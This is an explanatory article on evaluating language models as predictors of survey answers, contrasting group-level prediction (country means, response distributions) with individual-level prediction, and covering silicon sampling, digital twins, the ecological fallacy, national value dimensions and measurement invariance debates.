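# Testing AI models on predicting the preferences of groups and of individuals

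## What it means to predict a group's preferences or a person's

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it will answer almost any survey question. Since 2022, political scientists, pollsters and companies have asked such models how people would answer. The people may be a whole country, the voters of one party, or a single retired teacher whose earlier answers are on file. Predicting how a country divides on immigration is a different task from predicting what that teacher thinks about it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) found across 30 European countries that a model can do moderately well at the country-level task and still fail at the individual one. Anyone who builds or reads a test therefore has to know which task the score measures.

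Most of the vocabulary comes from survey research. An *item* is one survey question with its answer options. For example, an item in the World Values Survey, which compares values across many countries, asks whether employers should put nationals before immigrants when jobs are scarce, with options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A group's *response distribution* is the share of the group that chooses each option. Researchers usually give more weight to people the sample under-represents and leave out those who gave no real answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compute national distributions this way, so a value of 0.62 for an option means that it received 62 percent of the weighted substantive answers. If the options are numbered, say from 1 to 5, the average of a country's answers is the *country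 mean*. A *subgroup* is a part of the population that shares a trait such as age, sex, education or party, and it has its own distribution and mean. Estimating any of these is *group-level prediction*. *Individual-level prediction* estimates one particular person's answer, and the test scores the estimate against the answer that person gave.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *silicon sampling* for having a language model answer a survey many times, each time in the role of a different respondent described in the prompt. Pollsters use the term more loosely. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has applied it to companies that ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people. A *digital twin* simulates one real person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as a base model plus rich information about that individual.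 A silicon respondent may be based on ten facts, such as race, age and party, while a twin may draw on hours of interviews or hundreds of earlier survey answers.

Results also depend on how the request is worded. A *persona prompt* tells the model to answer as a person from Kenya, while a *forecasting prompt* tells it to predict how a person from Kenya would answer. Wedgwood and colleagues separate both from personalization, where the prompt only mentions that the user is Kenyan. On 101 questions from the World Values Survey, three of four models came closer to the real national distributions with forecasting prompts than with persona prompts, so a test report should state which it used. A forecasting prompt can also request the whole distribution of answers at once. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that the predicted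 distribution differed from the human one by 0.011 to 0.023 when the prompt requested the whole distribution and by 0.056 to 0.090 when it requested a single answer, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match.

### Resemblance, group prediction and individual prediction

If a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question without naming any country or person, the model will usually still pick an option. The researcher can then compare these default answers with those of different populations to see which they resemble. This comparison describes the model, but it is not evidence about the model's ability to predict anyone's answers, because the prompt did not ask for a prediction.

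In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) distinguish "representativeness", how closely a model's default answers resemble a population's, from "steerability", how well the model can match a group named in the prompt. Democrats and Republicans differ so much on guns that no single set of default answers can match both parties, but a steerable model could match each in turn. A model whose default answers don't resemble Republicans' may therefore still predict Republicans' answers very well, though the low resemblance is a reason to check.

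To test whether a model can predict a population's answers, a researcher needs a prompt that names the population and survey results showing how its members answered, which can be published percentages. To test whether it can predict one person's answer, the researcher needs that person's own answer and background information that distinguishes them from other respondents. A model told only that respondents live in Russia has no basis for predicting different answers for two of them.

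Researchers can simulate individual people and still be testing how well a model predicts a group's preferences. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a synthetic poll with one digital twin for each real panel member, between 3,398 and 6,700 twins in each of three survey waves. Pew applied survey weights to the twins' answers and combined them into estimates for the public and its subgroups, so the results are group-level predictions. Pew used twins partly so that the figures by party, age or race would automatically add up to the overall figure, as they do in a real survey.

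*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) classified 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents. Of these, 35 checked only the average answer to each item, 11 checked the distribution of answers, and only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

### What "a country's preference" can mean

Predicting a group's preferences also requires choosing which quantity to predict, because "what Egyptians prefer" can mean different things. Often it means the average answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 3 can come from a country where everybody picks 3 or from one where half the people pick 1 and the other half pick 5. Averages work well for ranking countries, but they cannot distinguish between these two. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in a footnote to *Towards Measuring the Representation of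 Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that summarising respondents by country overlooks considerable disagreement within each one.

The response distribution keeps more of that disagreement, and a prediction can get it badly wrong while getting the most common answer right. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that both real and simulated Americans most often named China when asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade. But 98 percent of the simulated respondents gave that answer, compared with 42 percent of the real ones. All other responses made up the remaining 2 percent in the simulation, whereas 10 percent of real respondents thought that the United States benefits more, 24 percent thought that both benefit equally, and 19 percent were unsure.

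A country can also express a preference by deciding something, in an election, a referendum or a vote on a list of proposals. The outcome depends on the distribution of preferences, on who takes part and on the rule. A proposal that 60 percent of the population supports passes by simple majority if everyone votes, but fails if the law demands two thirds. It also fails by simple majority if every opponent votes and only half of the supporters do, because 40 percent of the population then votes against it and 30 percent for it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies a quantity of this kind, the win rate of each policy proposal, which it calculates from individual choices, some real and some predicted. It finds that a random sample of participants, extended with a model's predictions for another 20 percent of the population, can reproduce the win rates of all participants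 better than the sample alone. The individual predictions matter in this comparison only through their effect on the win rates, so a wrong guess about one participant does no harm if an opposite error about another cancels it.

### A worked example with 100 people

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60 say yes. If a model has no information that distinguishes one person from another and predicts yes for everyone, it is right about 60 people, but its predicted distribution is 100 to 0 instead of 60 to 40.

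The model could instead assign 60 yes answers and 40 no answers at random, which would match the group's distribution exactly. Each of the 60 people who said yes would have a 60 percent chance of being assigned a yes, giving 36 correct predictions on average. Each of the 40 who said no would have a 40 percent chance of being assigned a no, adding 16 more for a total of 52. That is fewer than the 60 correct predictions the model would make by answering yes for everyone, even though that approach leaves out the minority entirely.

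| Prediction | People predicted correctly | Predicted distribution (yes to no) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 60 | 100 to 0 |
| 60 yes answers handed out at random | 52 on average | 60 to 40 |
| 60 yes answers, with all 40 no answers going to people who said yes | 20 | 60 to 40 |
| Each person's real answer | 100 | 60 to 40 |

The lower three rows all match the true distribution exactly, but the number of people predicted correctly ranges from 20 to 100, so a distribution score cannot distinguish them. Ahn and colleagues similarly note that shuffling the predictions for an item across people leaves the average and the distribution unchanged but removes every link to the individual. All four rows give the right winner under simple majority with full turnout.

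The result does not depend on the figure of 60. If a share *p* of the group holds the majority answer, predicting that answer for everyone is right with probability *p*, while assigning answers at random in the correct shares is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Predicting the majority answer is more accurate for any *p* between one half and one, and the gap is widest at *p* = 0.75, where the accuracies are 75 and 62.5 percent. Counting only correct individual predictions therefore rewards a model without personal information for ignoring minorities. If only the distribution is scored, a model can get full marks without any information about particular people.

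### How the field began

People were forecasting the behavior of groups, without being able to forecast that of their members, long before language models existed. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) traces this to 1662, when John Graunt found regularity in London's death records even though individual deaths remained unpredictable. A closer precedent is the Simulmatics Corporation, which began in 1959, sorted the American electorate into types of voter and predicted how each type would respond. It advised Kennedy's 1960 campaign, but its attempt to model the 1962 midterm elections for the New York Times failed.

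Argyle and colleagues brought language models into this line of work. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, and turned each one's traits into a short first-person backstory. They gave the backstory to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and recorded the probability it assigned to each candidate's name as the end of a sentence about the respondent's vote. GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate an average probability of 39.1 percent in 2012, when 40.4 percent of the respondents reported voting for him. The figures were 43.2 and 47.7 percent for the 2016 election, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent for the 2020 election, which took place after the model's training data ended.

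Their conclusion from this was about groups. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which patterns inside a model mirror those in human subpopulations, and wrote that it does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. In a further study with a wider range of questions, they chose not to evaluate individual answers. Their vote study did compare answers person by person, and the simulated vote matched the respondent's own in 85 to 89 percent of cases. But the backstory already contained the respondent's party identification, and among pure independents the match fell to between 53 and 62 percent.

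Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' default answers to 1,498 questions from Pew's American surveys with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. One of the newest models in the study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. It would have seemed highly representative of Democrats if only the most common answers were compared, but its distribution of answers left out most of the disagreement among them. Naming a group in the prompt brought most models' answers slightly closer to that group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

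Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries, using 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys and one model from Anthropic. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the model to predict how someone from a given country would respond, its answers moved towards that country's, sometimes much too far. For example, about 31 percent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent when the prompt named Russia.

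Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made the individual the target of prediction. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, and a simulation built on each transcript then answered survey questions that the same person had answered. The work became known for its figure of 85 percent, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out is normalised. The simulations matched participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic information reached about 70 percent on that scale.

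Park and colleagues have since revised their paper with newer models, and the revision reports raw agreement on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Simulations based on demographic information matched participants' answers 60.4 percent of the time. Simulations based on both interviews and earlier survey answers matched 72.8 percent of the time, and participants matched their own answers 79.5 percent of the time when asked again. Always predicting the most common answer in the sample scored 59.3 percent. Demographic information therefore added about one percentage point to that baseline, while interviews and surveys together added more than thirteen. Normalised scores, which divide accuracy by participants' agreement with themselves, need some caution because the baseline alone would score about 75 percent.

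Since then, researchers have shifted from asking whether simulated answers resemble the public's to asking whether they capture anything about a particular person that the average answer does not. The older question is still open too. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that Pew's digital twins did a poor job of estimating even the public mood.

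## Deciding which level to test

Most tests of language models as stand-ins for people still score predictions about groups, partly because some data is available only for groups. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, into a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. It asks a model to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. A few of the datasets came only as percentages for each group, so a test of individuals could not have used them.

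Easy access to group data does not make a group score useful for predicting individuals. Coverage is also uneven, despite the number of countries included. Only 8 of the 20 datasets used representative sampling, and Hu and colleagues present every question in English, even where respondents answered in another language. A model's training data may also include the published results, so the model could reproduce a figure instead of predicting it.

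Testers who use group data also don't have to protect personal records. Hu and colleagues computed most of their percentages from individual answers but released only the percentages. But this advantage is often small, because many surveys make individual answers available without names. Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets for all their person-by-person analysis. Privacy is a larger obstacle for tests that use long interviews, since what people say about their lives can identify them.

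There is also a statistical argument for testing groups. People misread questions, hesitate between neighbouring options and change their minds, so a single answer is an unreliable record of what someone thinks. Averaging over a thousand people cancels most of this random variation, but it also removes lasting differences between people. Ahn and colleagues could separate random variation from lasting differences because about 2,000 participants in one dataset had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They measured how far each answer was from the average answer to that question. Of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in these deviations, 61.2 percent persisted across the two occasions and 38.8 percent did not. Most of the variation that averaging removes in that dataset is therefore real information about the respondents.

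The best reason to test groups is that many users want to know about groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists survey piloting and population simulation among the uses for which a model should match a population's answers. A researcher piloting a questionnaire wants to know whether nearly everyone will choose the same option, and doesn't need to know which respondents will. A government considering a policy wants to know how many people support it. Even for these purposes, a single national figure can be too coarse, because a model may be right about overall support but wrong about support among the tenants or farmers whom the policy affects. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulations can deprive under-represented communities of the chance to influence decisions about them.

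### How much nationality explains

A tester might hope that a model with good knowledge of countries will also predict individuals fairly well. Whether it can depends on how the variance in people's answers divides:

total variance = variance between country means + average variance within countries

The first part divided by the total is the between-country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. If the share were 100 percent, everyone in a country would give the same answer. If it were zero, all countries would have the same mean, and knowing someone's nationality would not help predict their answer.

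Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, studied this division for values, meaning what people treat as important in life. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values varied in a way that would make them good candidates for measuring culture as something the members of a society share. On items where most countries agree, a model can come close to the country means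 by giving the same answer for every country.

Suppose that differences between countries account for 10 percent of the variance in individual answers. This figure is illustrative, not an estimate from Fischer and Schwartz. If a model predicts the exact mean of each person's country, the correlation between its predictions and individual answers is √0.10, or about 0.32. Its typical error, measured as a standard deviation, is √0.90, or about 95 percent, of the error from predicting the world average for everyone. If the tester scores the same predictions against country means, the correlation is 1.

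A cultural difference can look large even when only about 10 percent of the variance in answers lies between countries. This is the share if two countries of equal size answer a yes-or-no question and 34 percent say yes in one and 66 percent in the other. Most readers of a bar chart would see two societies that disagree, but someone who guesses each person's answer from nationality alone will be wrong for about one person in three. If the figures were 42 and 58 percent, the between-country share would be about 2.6 percent.

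No predictor could explain all of the remaining 90 percent, because part of it is noise. If the stable share that Ahn and colleagues measured also held within countries, about 55 of those 90 points would be lasting differences between people. Adding the 10 points from nationality would put the test-retest ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given that people change their answers, at about 65 percent of the total variance. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from one pool of participants to the whole world.

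The between-country share also differs by item, so a tester should compute it for the items in the test. It is probably larger for items about religion. In the survey data that Wedgwood and colleagues used, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco are well above the world average on religiosity, while China, Canada and Great Britain are well below it. Even on such items, a relationship between country means may not hold between individuals, and assuming it does is the ecological fallacy.

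### The case for testing individuals

An assistant usually advises one person at a time, and that person may disagree with most people in the same country. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. Ratings differed even among participants who had asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. No model satisfied everyone. Among American participants, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of being a given participant's favourite when shown with three others chosen at random.

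An assistant can ask what its user thinks or follow its instructions instead of guessing, and the user's opinion on immigration is irrelevant to most requests. The PRISM participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about the importance of alignment with values, which had an average rating of 54. Developers therefore don't need an individual-level test for many of the qualities people want in an assistant, but they do need one if they claim that the assistant can anticipate a particular user's opinions or choices.

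Averages can also hide worse outcomes for minorities. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone by average rating. All-white samples chose models that did better on average for the whole population than those chosen by representative samples, but non-white participants were worse off.

A tester can fix much of this without individual data by scoring the full response distribution or each subgroup separately. Sorensen and colleagues also recommend comparing distributions instead of average responses, though their reason is that the results are clearer, since groups of people and language models both produce a range of answers. A distribution still does not identify who holds the minority view, so it cannot help an assistant decide whether its current user holds it.

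Another objection to group tests is that a model can score well by repeating a stereotype. Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt improved the models' answers most clearly when the country's values differed from those of English-speaking countries in several ways at once, as in Jordan, Egypt and India. They suggest that the models retrieve a coarse but useful picture of such cultures. Naming Great Britain, Canada or the United States changed the answers considerably but improved them little, and Qwen3-235B's answers moved further from the real ones for all three countries. A coarse but accurate picture is good enough for someone who only needs a national forecast, but it may be worse than no information for predicting a secular Jordanian's answers.

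### How models flatten identity groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why training on online text might produce stereotypes. Text on the internet seldom records who wrote it. When a passage mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted, so a model trained on such passages may learn what outsiders think of the group. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours the typical answer for a group and erases differences within it, such as those between Black and white women. They call this flattening.

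They tested these ideas on four models from 2023, in studies with 3,200 participants that covered 16 demographic identities in the United States. Members of each group answered open questions, people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would, and the models answered in the role of a member. For a question about what life is like for the group, they made 24 comparisons per identity, applying six measures of similarity to each model. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 in the role of a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where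 answers differed little by identity.

They also object that an identity prompt can essentialise people by treating their identity as the reason for their answers. This objection affects how a tester should word a prompt as well as which level to test. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of group members, and making the model's output more random increased variety, but neither change removed the problem.

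These findings do not show that every tester needs individual data. Flattening reduces the spread of a group's answers, so a test of the response distribution can detect it. Misportrayal is harder to detect, because an answer based on an outsider's stereotype may match the group's average on a multiple-choice item even when the reasons behind it are wrong. The models tested are also old, and the paper makes no claim about models trained on text linked to its writers' identities. It accepts that researchers may still want simulated respondents for pilot studies, for research that would otherwise cost too much, or for questions that could distress real participants.

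A model can also score well on an individual-level test by relying on stereotypes, if the test reports only the average error. To find out whether the model has used anything about the individual, a tester has to compare it with the item-mean baseline, which predicts the average human answer to each item for every person.

### Subgroups and groups with shared values

Subgroups lie between the country and the person, and the same arithmetic applies to them. If country, age, sex and education together accounted for 15 percent of the variance in individual answers, predicting every subgroup mean perfectly would give a correlation of about 0.39 with those answers.

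Subgroup tests can reveal errors that average out in a national score. Hu and colleagues compared models' scores for a whole population with their scores for subgroups on the same question. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting an equal split among the options. Subgroup scores were lower by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 points for political affiliation or ideology, and 9.9 points for religiosity. The researchers had picked questions on which subgroups differ most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

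A tester cannot keep dividing the sample, however. If a survey of 1,000 people is split by two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education, each of the 24 groups has about 42 people. When half the people in a group say yes, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points, which is too wide to tell a good prediction from a mediocre one. Hu and colleagues therefore test one trait at a time, not combinations such as women aged 30 to 49.

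Groups can also consist of people who share values. Sorensen and colleagues include political and philosophical schools of thought, and particular values, among the attributes a model might have to reflect. Belonging to such a group may reveal more about someone's opinions than age or sex does. In the vote study by Argyle and colleagues, for example, GPT-3's predictions were much less accurate for independents than for respondents as a whole. The SimBench results suggest that groups defined by belief are also harder for models to predict. A tester should define such groups using different items from those the model has to predict, since otherwise the description of the group gives away part of the answer.

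### Pluralism and personalisation

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, face a similar choice. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their responses. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, object that these ratings typically come from fewer than 100 crowdworkers, most of them in the United States. They also argue that people can legitimately disagree about values, so one model trained on pooled ratings is unlikely to represent everyone adequately. Adapting a model to each user's feedback could give users more control and more useful answers, but it could also reinforce their biases, lead the model to make assumptions about them from a profile, and polarise society. The paper therefore proposes limits at three levels. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies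 would add their own, and users would adapt the model within both.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model can reflect whatever perspective the prompt specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 30 percent of the population would answer no, the model answers no 30 percent of the time.

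Distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism need different tests. Group-level survey data are enough to test distributional pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names the question sets from Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues as widely used tests of it. The same review treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism that takes one user's perspective. Testing personalisation requires that user's own answers. Testing Overton pluralism requires a list of reasonable answers, but not the number of people who hold each one.

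Sorensen and colleagues also propose a type of benchmark that estimates how much each member of a "jury" would like a response and combines these ratings into one score. The rule for combining them matters. Suppose three people rate response A at 9, 9 and 1, and response B at 6, 6 and 5. By the average, A wins with 6.3 against 5.7. By the rating of the least satisfied person, B wins with 5 against 1. The paper gives a formula that covers both rules and everything between them:

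w = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The formula gives the ordinary average when α = 0 and approaches the lowest rating as α grows. It is undefined at α = 1, so the paper uses the geometric mean there, and B already scores higher, 5.6 to 4.3.

Average ratings are not enough to apply the rules that protect the least satisfied. For a single response, the distribution of ratings is enough, because swapping two jurors' ratings does not change the result. But to find out whether the same people lose out repeatedly, a tester has to predict individuals' ratings, because separate distributions for each decision do not show who lost out.

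### Predicting a majority view and adopting it

A model can predict what most people in a country think without expressing that opinion itself. Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the real distribution of answers in each country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the model how someone from the country would answer reduced the distance by 0.073 compared with its default answers, while only mentioning that the user came from that country reduced it by 0.007. The researchers take no position on whether a closer match would be better.

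An assistant has good reasons not to adopt the majority view. Its user may belong to the minority. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and that it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach and associates steerable pluralism with the user's right to decide. Individual preferences are not always a safe guide either, because they can conflict with the person's own interests or with other people's, as the PRISM paper notes.

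A tester should measure prediction with forecasting prompts and measure adoption separately, with ordinary questions from users. A large distance from the national distribution is an error in a forecast, but it may be what the developer intended in an answer to a user.

The following table matches common uses to the level that a test must measure.

| Intended use | Level | What to score |
|---|---|---|
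| Ranking countries on a value or an opinion | Country | Country means |
| Checking whose views a model knows | Country and subgroup | Response distributions, using forecasting prompts |
| Piloting a survey question | Population the survey will cover | Response distribution |
| Estimating support for a policy | Country and affected subgroups | Response distributions |
| Forecasting a referendum or an election | People who vote | Share of the vote and the outcome |
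| Finding out whether the same people lose on several decisions | Individual | Each person's answers across all the decisions |
| Filling in a respondent's missing answers, or building a digital twin | Individual | That person's own answers, compared with the item-mean baseline |
| Anticipating one user's opinions or choices | Individual | The user's own answers, compared with predictions from country and subgroup alone |
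| Presenting the range of reasonable views | Neither group nor individual | How many of the reasonable views the response includes |
| Deciding which opinions an assistant should express | Neither group nor individual | No prediction score can settle this |

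## National value dimensions and what populations choose

Researchers who compare countries' values usually combine the country means of several survey questions into a *value dimension*, a scale such as individualism versus collectivism on which each country has one position. The best-known dimensions come from the social psychologists Geert Hofstede and Shalom Schwartz and the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Scores are available for dozens of countries, so other researchers use them to explain what populations watch and vote for, and recently to score language models.

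### How the dimensions are built

Hofstede, Schwartz, and Inglehart and Welzel used different questions and samples but followed the same main steps. They averaged the answers to each item within each country, which gave a table with one row per country and one column per item. They then looked for columns that vary together. If countries with a high average on one item also tend to have a high average on another, both items may reflect the same dimension. Factor analysis, a common method for this step, replaces many correlated columns with a few weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible. A country's score on a dimension is its value on one of these combinations.

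Hofstede worked with more than 100,000 questionnaires that employees of IBM's foreign subsidiaries filled in between 1967 and 1973. Trained as a psychologist, he first tried to analyse the answers across individuals, which he describes in *The concept of culture* as a long struggle. He derived his four dimensions by analysing the averages of 40 countries. Power distance is how far people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. Individualism means putting personal interests above those of the group. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations, and masculinity is how far a society expects men to be assertive and women to be modest. Later work added long-term orientation and indulgence. Because all the respondents worked for one company, the national samples were similar in occupation but left out most of each country's population.

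The dimensions that a survey reveals also depend on its questions. Hofstede (2019) recalls that the Chinese Values Survey, built from values that Chinese scholars had named, did not reveal uncertainty avoidance because it lacked the relevant questions. The IBM survey had missed a dimension for the same reason. The Chinese survey revealed that dimension, which he later renamed long-term orientation. He considered the dimension missing from each survey as important as the ones it had found. A set of dimensions is therefore not a complete list of how countries differ.

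Schwartz began with a theory about problems that every society has to solve, such as how independent individuals should be of their groups. His respondents, mostly teachers and students, rated several dozen values by how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives. He kept the values that seemed to have a similar meaning in each country and analysed their national averages. The result was seven cultural orientations, including hierarchy (accepting unequal roles) and egalitarianism (treating people as moral equals).

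Inglehart and Welzel used the World Values Survey to describe national values on two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and combines answers about the importance of God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and combines answers about happiness, trust in other people, homosexuality, signing petitions, and whether economic security should come before having a say. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, reported that the two dimensions account for about 70 percent of the cross-national variance in these ten indicators.

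That 70 percent refers to differences between country averages. Steel and Taras (2010), in *Culture as a consequence*, combined 508 studies of work-related values and found that up to 90 percent of the variance lay within countries. If 90 percent of the variance in the ten indicators also lay within countries, the two dimensions would explain 70 percent of the remaining 10 percent, or about 7 percent of the variance between people.

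### Why a dimension of countries need not exist among people

National averages don't show whether the same people hold two values. For example, countries that rate authority as important also tend to rate humility as important, so Schwartz puts both values in his cultural dimension of hierarchy. In his model of individuals, the two values are on opposite sides, since people who want to command seldom put much weight on being humble. A hierarchical society needs some people who give orders and others who defer, so both values can be common there without being common in the same person. Schwartz therefore uses a separate list of ten values to describe individuals.

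Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index has a similar problem. It combines answers about stress at work, a preference for keeping to company rules and an intention to stay with the employer. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he found that these answers were correlated across countries but not across individual employees, so adding up one person's three answers does not measure a trait of that person.

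A small invented data set in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a commentary on an epidemiological study, shows how much group-level and individual-level results can differ. It has 16 people in four groups, and each person has a score on variables A and B. The last column of the table is calculated here from the individual scores.

| Group | Each member's scores (A, B) | Mean A | Mean B | Correlation within the group |
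|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3), (1, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.87 |
| 2 | (1, 4), (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 0) | 1.75 | 2.00 | −0.95 |
| 3 | (2, 5), (3, 2), (2, 4), (4, 1) | 2.75 | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| 4 | (3, 6), (4, 3), (3, 5), (5, 1) | 3.75 | 3.75 | −0.98 |

Across all 16 people, A and B correlate at −0.07, and within every group people with a higher A have a lower B. But the group means correlate at 0.998, so a researcher who saw only the means would conclude that A and B measure almost the same thing.

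### Robinson's correlations

The best-known real example uses the 1930 United States census. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson calculated the same correlations across about 97 million people aged ten and over, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine regions.

| Traits | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
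| Being born abroad and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The regional correlation between race and illiteracy is more than four times the individual one. For immigration and illiteracy, the state and individual correlations have opposite signs. About 9.9 percent of people born abroad could not read and write, compared with 3.1 percent of people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This was probably because immigrants had settled mainly in states where the native-born population was better educated. Inferring from the state figures that immigrants were more literate would be an *ecological fallacy*, a term that dates from 1958 according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*.

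Robinson also gave the exact relation between the levels. Solved for the correlation among individuals, it is:

r = ηₓ · ηᵧ · r_group + √(1 − ηₓ²) · √(1 − ηᵧ²) · r_within

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_group is the correlation between the group averages, weighted by group size, and r_within is the average correlation inside the groups. ηₓ² and ηᵧ² are the shares of each trait's variance that lie between groups. For countries, each is the between-country share from the previous section.

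If that share is 10 percent for both a value and a behaviour, the formula becomes r = 0.10 × r_group + 0.90 × r_within. Even a correlation of 0.9 between country averages adds only 0.09 to the correlation among individuals. If the correlation inside countries is −0.1, the two parts cancel, and the value and the behaviour are uncorrelated among individuals overall.

The same formula explains why Robinson's correlations are higher for regions than for states. Merging states into regions reduces the share of variance that lies between areas, which raises the correlation between area averages. Merging also raises the average correlation within areas, which lowers the correlation between averages, but Robinson found this effect to be weaker. A researcher who groups countries into a few cultural zones should therefore expect stronger correlations between zone averages than between country averages,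 even if the people are the same.

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. For forecasts about countries, however, the correlation between countries is the relevant one. Similarly, someone in 1930 guessing a state's illiteracy rate from its share of immigrants would have done best to guess low for states with many immigrants. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the individual figures as the only true ones, a habit that *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises in epidemiology.

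### The dispute over comparability

Comparing country averages also assumes that an answer has a similar meaning everywhere, a property survey methodologists call *measurement invariance*. Researchers usually test for it by fitting a statistical model in which a hidden value produces the answers to several items. They then check whether, across countries, the same items belong together, each item is equally sensitive to the value, and people with the same level of the value give the same average answer. Many methodologists think country averages are comparable only if all three conditions hold at least approximately.

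Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the scales of Inglehart and Welzel for measurement equivalence. They found that the items correlated with one another in meaningfully similar ways only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that these tests apply the wrong standard. Their scales combine separate components, as the Human Development Index combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so the components do not have to correlate within every country. They argued that random errors in individual answers cancel out in national averages, and that the scores are valid because they relate strongly to other national facts, such as how democratic a country is.

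A later paper by Welzel and colleagues (2021), *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, added a statistical argument. When nearly everyone in a country answers near one end of a scale, answers vary little, so items can appear unrelated even if they mean the same thing there as elsewhere. A failed invariance test may therefore be a side effect of the difference in averages that the researcher wants to study.

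*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman et al., 2022) defended the tests. Its most important point is that a larger sample does not remove errors that people in a country share. Suppose two populations hold a value equally strongly, with a true average of 3.0, but people in one of them tend to agree with any statement, which adds 0.4 to their answers. A sample of 10,000 people from that population will show an average of 3.4, just as a sample of 100 would. A strong correlation with democracy does not rule out this kind of error, because the tendency to agree may be related to schooling or wealth.

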